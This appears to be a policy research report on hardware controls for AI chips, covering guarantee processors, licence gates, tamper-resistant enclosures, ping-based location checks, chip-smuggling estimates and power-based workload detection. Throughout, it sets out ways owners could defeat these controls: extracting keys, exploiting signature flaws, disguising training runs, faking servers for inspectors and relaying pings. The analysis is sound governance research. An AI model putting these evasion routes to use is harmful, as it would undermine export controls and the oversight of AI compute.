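The design puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt, or block it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

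The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so an authorised update can change them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor block the AI chip unless it receives an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The update may contain new rules or just security fixes.

Owners would have reason to worry about what else such a processor might do, since it sees all their data. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) requires that the hardware give nobody a hidden way to spy on its owner. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that anyone could check it. The processor could report only a conclusion, such as that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, and keep the details inside the enclosure.

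To reach that conclusion, it has to add up work done on many chips without counting any of it twice. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method in which each chip keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and sends the list along with its data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. A's list then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips routinely exchange.

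An operator could still try to cheat by disguising the result of one training run as ordinary data and feeding it into a new run. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. An auditor could inspect outside data and sign its hash, or the guarantee processor could accept only data whose hash had been on record for some months. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, an operator would need ten runs in a row and more than two years of waiting to reach 10²⁷.

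The enclosure largely determines how much FlexHEG could replace other forms of oversight. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early version of the proposal, argued that checking compliance on the device would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even inspections by people. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think could be ready in one to three years but which would still need inspectors.

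In Ansari's comparison, a single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of security blocks spread across a chip, but the whole scheme then depends on that processor. Nobody has yet published how much passing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip.

### General rules and case-by-case licences

A guarantee processor could enforce the same rule on everyone, for example that any training run above a certain size must include a specified safety test. It could also require a licence that an authority grants to individual developers, perhaps after an audit. The two uses need almost the same technology but give the authority very different power.

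A general rule gives the authority little opportunity to favour one company or punish another, and nobody has to review applications. But the hardware can apply a rule only to what it can detect. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system made of several neural networks, each trained separately to handle certain kinds of input. A chip training one of these networks cannot detect that the network is part of a larger system, so the whole system could exceed a size limit even though each network stays within it. Petrie and colleagues expect that splitting a system into smaller parts would make it less capable, and that setting limits somewhat lower could compensate for this workaround.

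An authority that grants licences can consider facts that no chip can detect, such as who will benefit from the work or whether the developer broke the rules last year. This discretion would also let it withhold licences for bad reasons. If a chip cannot run at all without a licence, the authority can shut down a company by not replying to its application.

Petrie and colleagues propose to limit this power with a *baseline ruleset*, a list of uses that stay available even when a licence lapses. It could allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous. It could also allow models that an authority had signed as safe, so most chips that only run finished models might never need a licence. The baseline has to be permanent to protect owners, but this is risky because the authority could not force anyone to install a correction if it had a loophole. People may also discover what a model can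 do long after the authority has signed it as safe.

A company or government that owns chips could also commit them to certain rules for a fixed period, with no way to withdraw early, on condition that a rival did the same. Each side would renew its commitment some time before the old one expired, so if one side did not renew, the other would have warning.

### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors with features that customers could unlock by licence. It announced the scheme in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. According to the technology site TechSpot, buyers of certain Xeon server processors could pay extra to activate specialised circuits built into the chip.

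Intel's pay-to-unlock scheme didn't last. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that Intel offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons but not on the Xeon 6. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* takes as a sign that development has ended. About 15 years earlier, Intel had sold activation codes for extra features on a cheap desktop processor, but soon dropped them after a hostile reception. TechRadar comments that buyers generally expect to get everything the hardware can do when they pay for it.

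Intel On Demand shows that a large chip maker can put licence checks into ordinary server processors and ship them. It is weaker evidence that customers would accept operating licences, because it withheld only optional features, whereas a chip without a valid operating licence would stop doing its main job. Customers also had less reason to bypass On Demand, since they would have avoided a fee, while a laboratory that bypassed an export control would gain computing power it could not lawfully buy.

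BIS, the US agency that administers export controls, explains that if a product's encryption needs a licence key or signed certificate to switch it on, the main encryption controls do not apply until someone activates it. A government could follow this precedent for AI chips, with lighter rules for shipping a locked chip and stricter ones for issuing its licences.

### What people have built by late 2026

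In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches and FlexHEG, along with on-chip metering, as technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. No working version of Petrie's firmware design appears to have become public by December 2026, more than two years after the estimate of three to six months. No working version of the security blocks appears to have become public either, and they would require a chip maker to change its designs.

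FlexHEG has a partial prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a device that measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside. It covers the measuring part of the proposal but has no sealed enclosure or access to the chip's data.

The closest thing to a working licence gate comes from computer security research and runs on an FPGA. El-Hadedy built the gate, described in *WADJET* (2026), to stop faulty or hostile software from misusing an accelerator. Normally, the software writes a job's settings into the accelerator one at a time, and the accelerator runs with whatever settings it receives. With the gate, a separate circuit board approves each job, encrypts it and gives it a sequence number. The gate is the only route to the accelerator, and it writes the settings itself only after checking the whole job and confirming that the job's number is higher than any earlier job's.

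El-Hadedy tested the gate on a small FPGA running a language model. Each pass through the model takes 210 jobs. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job, or roughly two milliseconds per pass.

This is the most detailed form of approval, with one permission for every matrix multiplication. The board approves only the size of each calculation, its settings and where its data are stored. It does not check the data itself, so the gate would release the same jobs if someone replaced the model's weights.

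The gate also relies on trusted software to load its secret key at start-up and to control resets. A reset erases the key and the record of past jobs. El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope and assumes that untrusted software cannot trigger a reset. This is reasonable when the owner wants the gate to work, but an owner who wanted to escape a regulator could turn off the power, load a new key and approve their own jobs.

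## How well signing and licensing withstand the chip's owner

Computer security usually protects a machine's owner from outsiders. A bank wants secure boot on its servers because altered firmware could help a thief rob it. Operating licences instead restrict the owner, who gains the most if the protection fails. The owner can put the chip on a workbench, buy spares to practise on, and keep trying for as long as the chip is useful.

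Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, estimated that one gaming card free of NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining could earn about $5 a day, or $5,000 a day for someone with 1,000 cards. A laboratory that could not lawfully buy advanced AI chips would have a much stronger motive than a miner to bypass a chip's limits.

CNAS warned in 2024 that makers do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. Drawing on interviews with hardware-security academics, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. The equipment for examining and altering finished chips is also getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip makers need similar methods to find manufacturing faults.

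### One-off and scalable attacks

An attacker has to repeat a *one-off attack* on every chip, for example by opening each one and altering its circuits. A *scalable attack* works on every chip of the same design once someone has found it. A flaw in the firmware that checks licences could allow a scalable attack.

As an invented example, suppose a one-off attack costs $5 million to develop and $50,000 in laboratory work per chip, while a scalable attack costs $50 million to find and $10 per chip to apply. The scalable attack would then be cheaper in total for anyone attacking more than 900 chips.

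| Chips unlocked | One-off attack | Scalable attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.05 million | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $55 million | $50.01 million |
| 10,000 | $505 million | $50.1 million |
| 100,000 | $5.005 billion | $51 million |

The one-off attack is cheaper for up to about 900 chips. For 100,000 chips, roughly the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for training a leading model, the one-off attack costs $50,050 per chip and the scalable attack costs $510 per chip. If better physical protection doubled the laboratory work, the one-off attack would cost about $10 billion in total, but the scalable attack would still cost $51 million.

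Petrie designed his security blocks mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip. At the prices in the example, $1 billion would pay for one-off attacks on 19,900 chips or a scalable attack on every chip of that design.

Putting thousands of blocks on a chip makes one-off attacks more expensive, but it doesn't help if all the blocks share a design flaw. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block and having auditors check the chip's layout for any route that would let useful work bypass the blocks.

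Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add defences against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its power supply. Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found that such defences take a lot of space, power and design effort. Space may be the smallest problem here, since 10,000 blocks of 80,000 transistors each would still use only 1% of the transistors in an H100.

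If chips share a secret, an attacker who extracts it from one chip can use it on all of them. Petrie's main design avoids this by storing only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret to extract. If a block does need a secret, he would give each block a different one.

Some rules also fail if an attacker alters only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a cap on how many chips can work together. A few altered chips could pass data between groups that are supposed to be separate. Licences are stronger in this respect because every chip needs its own licence.

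### Commercial, non-state and state attackers

Ansari sorts attackers into three classes.

**Commercial actors** want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, or rearrange their work so it didn't look like AI training. Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware and secure boot can in principle deal with attacks on firmware and licence checks, if manufacturers enforce them properly.

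**Well-resourced non-state actors** could operate from countries with lax enforcement. They could also attack the hardware with equipment that anyone can buy, but only on selected chips, not on an industrial scale.

States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and rewire it. Ansari worries more about weaknesses planted during design or manufacture, because doing this to thousands of chips is expensive. Petrie adds that a state may take part in making the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. He suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. This is slow, and O'Gara and colleagues note that hidden changes become harder to find as chips become more complex.

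These classes describe who can find an attack, but many more people may be able to use it. A group with a good laboratory could find a scalable attack and sell it to companies that have no laboratory. Even a regulator who expects only commercial evasion has to consider what more capable attackers might publish or sell.

### Locks that have failed

NVIDIA's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining was supposed to roughly halve the efficiency of mining Ethereum (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). It failed on the first card that had it, within three weeks of the card going on sale, when NVIDIA mistakenly released a driver without the full limit. The repair covered only cards shipped from mid-May.

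The signature check worked correctly, since the faulty driver carried a genuine NVIDIA signature. Smith pointed out that the driver had no expiry date and that NVIDIA could not stop people from sharing it. NVIDIA then required a newer driver for future cards, but owners of earlier cards could keep using the faulty one. A regulator who signed the wrong firmware would have the same problem with chips already in use.

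NVIDIA's mining limit did delay full-speed mining. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reports that NiceHash, a mining software company, removed the limit completely in 2022, more than a year after its launch, and included the bypass in software for its customers. Ethereum stopped relying on mining soon afterwards, so NVIDIA needed the limit for less than two years. A limit on an AI chip may have to last longer, because the chip can stay useful for more than two years.

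**AMD's signature flaw.** A flaw in signature checking that became known in 2025 lets a machine's administrator load unapproved microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor works, on AMD processors from the Zen 1 to Zen 5 generations. A full repair requires an update from the machine's maker. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) rates the flaw as highly severe. An outsider would first need administrator powers to exploit it, but the machine's owner already has them.

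Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update cannot fully fix the flaw. Most owners have good reason to install the maker's update, because the flaw puts their own data at risk, but an owner who wanted to escape a licence would leave it unfixed.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. AMD planned no fix. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on such a protected area in the main processor.

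Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope, meaning it does not promise to defend against them. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), but sometimes does more than it promises. In December 2025 it released firmware to fix a different flaw that required physical access to exploit, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

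*TEE Anchor* (2026) says that fully fixing the flaw behind the October attack would require changing the processor's hardware. It also notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. This protection does little to help a regulator if the guards work for the operator it is trying to check.

### Cryptography that ages inside the chip

Signing can also fail if someone finds a faster way to break the algorithm. An attacker who could factor very large numbers fast enough could work out real signing keys of the type in the toy example. They could then sign firmware for every chip that trusts the key, without stealing anything or opening a chip.

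On most computers, a software update can replace an obsolete signature algorithm. In an AI chip, part of the signature check may be in the boot ROM, which nobody can change. Ansari notes that if an algorithm built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. A maker could issue firmware that uses a newer algorithm to check everything loaded after it. But if the boot ROM still accepted the old type of signature, an attacker who could forge one could replace that firmware.

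A chip designer has to choose an algorithm that will stay secure through years of design, manufacture and use. Large quantum computers may be able to break elliptic-curve signatures, which Petrie chose for his main design because the circuit is small. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for *post-quantum* algorithms, which should resist such computers. Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per block is for elliptic-curve signatures, so designers would need a new estimate for a post-quantum block.

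AI has made it harder to predict how long a cryptographic algorithm will stay secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use, but the HAWK result shows the danger of building a new algorithm into silicon before researchers have tested it thoroughly.

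On 2 December 2026 the US government called for a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards. Eight technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, so the effect on chip signing is unknown.

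Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. If the weaknesses affect chip signatures, owners of existing chips may not be able to make a similar change.

Future chips could use several algorithms at once. If four types of security block each used a different algorithm and controlled a quarter of a chip's blocks, breaking one algorithm would leave three quarters of the chip's blocks locked. Similarly, a new boot ROM could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics.

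Blocks could instead share a secret key with the authority, which avoids depending on public-key mathematics, but an attacker might extract the key. In Petrie's design without cryptography, each licence reveals 50 of a block's secret bits, and he estimates that 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of them. Forging the next licence for one block would then take about 33 million guesses, or roughly a year if the block allowed one guess per second.

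### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware *tamper-proof* if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it. Tamper-evident hardware is meant only to let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply.

Petrie and colleagues want a tamper-proof enclosure for FlexHEG, although they expect early versions may have to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to build one. Radio waves or a fine wire mesh inside the enclosure could detect a break-in. The chip could then destroy itself with acid or a thin layer of material that burns.

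Most of these sensors need power, so an attacker might open the enclosure while the chip is switched off. One solution is to derive the chip's key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer produce the key.

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. False alarms are another problem. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Few operators would accept a system that destroyed a chip at every alarm.

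Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is the better standard. For commercial and non-state attackers, breaking the lock only needs to cost more than obeying the rules. For states, an attack only needs to leave evidence, much as nuclear inspectors rely on finding signs of cheating instead of making it impossible. A state that secretly altered thousands of chips would have to hide the traces on all of them, because traces on a single chip would be enough for an inspector. CNAS is more cautious, saying that tamper-evident hardware may be enough where occasional inspections are possible.

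Ansari's argument is convincing for chips at a known site, if the owner lets inspectors in and fears being caught. It doesn't work for smuggled chips, because inspectors won't know where to look. It is also of little use against a state that has decided to leave a treaty, since that state may break the locks openly.

Tamper evidence also does little against scalable attacks. A firmware flaw, a leaked signing key or a broken algorithm lets an attacker unlock a chip without touching its enclosure. A weakness planted in the factory is already inside when the maker seals the enclosure. So inspectors could find every seal intact in a data centre where the licences no longer restricted any of the chips. Tamper-evident hardware would still need independent review of the firmware and a way to replace old algorithms.

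*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic about relying on the AI chip to check itself. It expects these self-checks to have flaws that would take a major effort to repair, which could mean replacing millions of chips. It suggests putting the checks in separate hardware, which designers could make secure without compromising the AI chip's performance.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system of this type that could work with existing AI chips and, in principle, use parts already on the market. To prevent tampering, it would 
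rely on guards and inspectors as well as seals and signing keys. The guards and inspectors would control access to the site and check that the equipment was correctly installed and wired, but they would not have to examine the inside of each chip.

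## Checking where a chip is

The AI chips on sale today need no operating licence, so a smuggler only has to move a chip to be able to use it. Location checks are meant to detect when a chip has left the country or building where its owner is allowed to keep it.

### The scale of smuggling

A chip often changes hands several times before anyone uses it. NVIDIA may sell it to a server builder, which sells the finished server to a distributor, which sells it to one of many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that NVIDIA and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but BIS may need other governments' help to see their records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade, company and Chinese government records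 to trace three likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure appears in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The closest match is the central estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000, in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

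Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 378,000 chips, or 452,000 *H100-equivalents*, which express the computing power of a mixed group of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's 466,000 is a count of chips, and comes to about 663,000 H100-equivalents because many of those chips were newer and faster than the H100.

Epoch AI reached its total in two ways. It first listed chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing, about 157,000 in all, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Two cases make up most of the list. In one, US prosecutors accuse people who worked for the server builder Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, although in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported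 at least 136,000 GPUs. NVIDIA could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the other 50,000 may or may not be in China.

The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. It follows CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

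The largest source of uncertainty in estimates of chip smuggling is how much goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with 25% as the middle value. If they had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 1 million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is large, so the case for better checks does not depend on the exact figure.

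### Timing a reply

A ping-based location check works like this:

1. The verifier runs or rents a server at a known place, called a *landmark*.
2. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

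The chip's maximum distance from the sender is *d = vt/2*, where *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the delay before the reply arrives. The product is halved because the signal travels out and back. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled 4,000 km in total, so the chip is at most 2,000 km away.

The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 5 of the 20 milliseconds and the server did not allow for it, this alone would add 500 km to the limit. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is near.

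The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply. The chip would look nearer only if it answered before the random number arrived, or if the signal travelled faster than the formula assumes. The signal can travel somewhat faster, because radio signals move through air at about 300,000 km a second. A cautious verifier would use that speed, which raises the limit from 2,000 km to 3,000 km.

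Suppose the Malaysian firm from the earlier example keeps its chips just across the border from Singapore, and replies to a landmark in Singapore are due within 10 milliseconds. If the firm moved the chips to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away in southern China, a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 by a perfectly straight radio link. The firm could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to receive the challenge and forward it to the chip, but the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

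The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam. Using several landmarks helps, because each one sets a maximum distance and the chip must lie within all of them. CSET's report estimates that between 39 and 500 landmarks are needed worldwide, according to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that combine the delays to find a chip's most likely position. Such an estimate is useful if the owner is honest. An owner who adds delays can shift it, but the maximum distances stay valid.

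These checks work only if no other device can produce the chip's signature. If the owner extracts the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia can sign the replies on time while the real chip trains models in Shenzhen, and the server would not detect the substitution. The October 2025 attack on protected processors, which undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, shows that owners with physical access can sometimes extract such secrets.

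Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences between chips instead of a stored key. Their method recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A regulator would need to know whether the method still worked with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, some of them ageing or running hot, and whether a computer could imitate a recorded fingerprint.

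### Other ways to find a chip

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges location methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only ping-based checks and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods for effectiveness.

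| Method | Meets all four CSET criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald | A way to cheat or a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | Yes | High | Extract the chip's key |
| Physical inspection | Yes | High | Show the inspector dummy servers |
| Mail-in inspection | No | High | Bring a chip back only when asked |
| Video inspection | No | Medium | Stage the scene or fake the video |
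| GPS | No | Not rated | Send false satellite signals |
| Network-based estimate | No | Not rated | Route traffic through another country |
| Inventory software | No | Not rated | Enter false records |

GPS is the most precise of these methods when it works. But its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. An aerial on the roof would pick up the signals, but then the verifier would have to trust the cable between the aerial and the chip.

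Network-based estimates of a chip's location are based on the networks it connects to, and can help spot careless smugglers. But a determined smuggler can connect the chip through a rented server in the permitted country, so that it appears to be there. A ping-based check is harder to fool this way because the detour delays the chip's reply.

Video is cheaper than sending someone, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. They suggest walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go, which makes a prepared recording less useful.

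The two assessments disagree about mail-in inspections. In the version that Avellar and Grunewald rate highly, the owner has to return particular chips at short notice. If a tenth of a shipment has disappeared, a random request for 20 chips has an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip, which the smuggler would then have to retrieve in time. CSET finds the method insufficiently secure. A chip that arrives in the post shows that the owner can get hold of it, but not where it was running a week earlier.

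Physical inspections can also fail. According to the 2026 indictment in the Supermicro case, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the accused set up non-working copies of servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that equipment works, in addition to reading its label. A signed reply to a ping would be one way to test this, since a dummy server has no key to sign with.

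### Costs

CSET compared ping-based checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET still recommends a small number of inspections alongside the pings, and Feldgoise sees them as especially useful for following up suspicious results.

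The result is plausible because the main costs of a ping-based system are the software and the landmarks. Testing one more chip costs almost nothing, whereas an inspector has to travel to each site. But the number of scenarios is weak evidence of how realistic they are. If smugglers found a cheap way to copy keys, pings would miss their chips in every country at once, however little each ping cost. Feldgoise acknowledges that ping-based checks have serious limitations. He says that location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know how much.

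The cost also depends on where the chip signs its reply. R Street Institute summarises three options from the CSET report: ordinary software, which is cheapest but least secure; dedicated hardware, which is most secure but would leave out every chip already sold; and firmware, which CSET recommends as a compromise. Firmware signing still does not cover every export-controlled chip, because some lack the protected area needed to prove their identity.

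In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, made an early case for a much cheaper version of the idea. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a system requiring no new hardware would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or under $10 per chip for 100,000 chips.

Experts differ on how soon such a system could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimates that it will take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald, writing a year later, list it among methods that could be in place in about a year. Their estimate concerns export controls, where a check can be useful even if a skilled attacker could defeat it. Rival states verifying a treaty would need more confidence in the result.

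Alerts also cost money to investigate. If a million chips had weekly checks and one compliant chip in a thousand failed because of a network fault, investigators would receive about 1,000 false alarms a week. Grouping alerts by site would reduce the number considerably, since one broken cable can stop thousands of chips from reporting. Investigators would still have to deal with the rest, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for BIS in the 2027 financial year would fully close its resource gap.

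### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free service that lets customers see where their GPUs are, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

Until recently, customers could choose whether to use the service. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require it for *neoclouds* (companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the products are where they should be. One reseller with a business in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

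This could give NVIDIA earlier warning of missing chips than occasional visits do. But it covers customers who have reason to stay on good terms with the company, and a front company set up for one large purchase has much less to lose. *5G CATS* (2026) also notes that both NVIDIA's service and landmark systems only report whether a chip is inside the permitted region and leave enforcement to others.

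As an alternative, *5G CATS* proposes a separate chip that checks location through the 5G mobile network and can act against a device that breaks the rules. That would make the check a form of central approval.

A regulator that wanted to rely on NVIDIA's data would need to know how the service establishes a chip's location. A timed reply to a landmark limits how far away the chip can physically be, while an address entered by the customer requires trusting the customer. The regulator would also need access to the raw results, because NVIDIA would be reporting on its own customers.

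### Offline data centres

Some data centres, including those for military or other secret work, have no internet connection, so a ping cannot reach their chips. A ping also cannot reach chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and Avellar and Grunewald list this period before installation as a weakness of the method. A smuggler could divert a shipment before any of its chips had answered a ping.

Supporters of mandatory checks reply that operators of offline sites could use another method. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, notes that the proposed US law on chip location does not prescribe a technology and would allow periodic on-site audits. This answers the objection for a handful of secure facilities whose owners accept visits, but if many customers declared their sites offline, the authority would again need the expensive inspections that pings were supposed to reduce.

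Machines at an offline site could also check that their neighbours are still present. An industry expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that do this regularly. A smuggler could not remove a few machines without the others detecting it, but could move the whole group. Somebody would also still have to collect the results from the site.

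For chips in transit, the authority could set a deadline for each chip's first response. A missed deadline would give investigators a reason to ask the buyer about the chip while the shipping records were still recent, though it would not reveal where the chip had gone.

### Feasibility and security

In May 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure, reliable cooperation between countries and intensive checks. This objection is stronger against continuous, precise tracking than against ping-based checks, which can run once a week and only have to show that a chip is within a certain distance. The CAIS Action Fund says NVIDIA agrees that it can provide location checks in software.

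The R Street Institute accepts that researchers have shown that a global network of landmarks is feasible, but is concerned that it would make chips less secure. It argues that giving a GPU's protected area a new route to the network would defeat the area's purpose. Attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic or interfere with network delays.

The first of these fears seems overstated. A ping could travel through the host computer, as the H100's attestation reports already do, without connecting the protected area directly to the internet. Any new code in that area would still need independent review. An attack on the landmarks would mostly waste investigators' time by causing missed or late replies, and would not make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

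R Street Institute also suggests that smugglers could keep chips in areas where the estimates are ambiguous. Landmarks close to the relevant borders would shrink those areas, at some extra cost.

### Remote use

A chip that stays in a permitted country passes every location check, even if a Chinese company rents it over the internet. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimate leaves out such rentals because US rules generally allowed them at the time.

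The United States has since tightened those rules. In November 2026 BIS issued restrictions on remote access. Martin says they require companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

A location check cannot enforce a rule about who rents a chip, but it can help keep the chip with a company that has customer records and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Once the chip is in a Chinese laboratory, the United States has neither customer records nor a way to cut off the user. Avellar and Grunewald suggest finding out who is using chips that have stayed in place by auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to each customer. These audits would require much more access to the companies' business than a location check does.

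## Sensors and network taps that check what chips are doing

A chip can pass every location check and still be used for forbidden training, so a verifier also needs evidence of the chip's work. Power sensors can show what kind of work a chip is doing without revealing the model or its data. Network taps can record traffic into and out of a cluster, so that the verifier can later check whether the declared work accounts for that traffic.

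### Why training and inference draw power differently

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During inference, when a model answers a question, each token goes through the model's layers in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's weights to reduce its errors, and an optimiser update, which makes those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computation as running inference on them.

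These steps also load different parts of the chip. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic circuits busy. The optimiser update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update does the most to make training recognisable. In a large cluster, the chips also pause at regular intervals to exchange results, and their power use falls at the same time.

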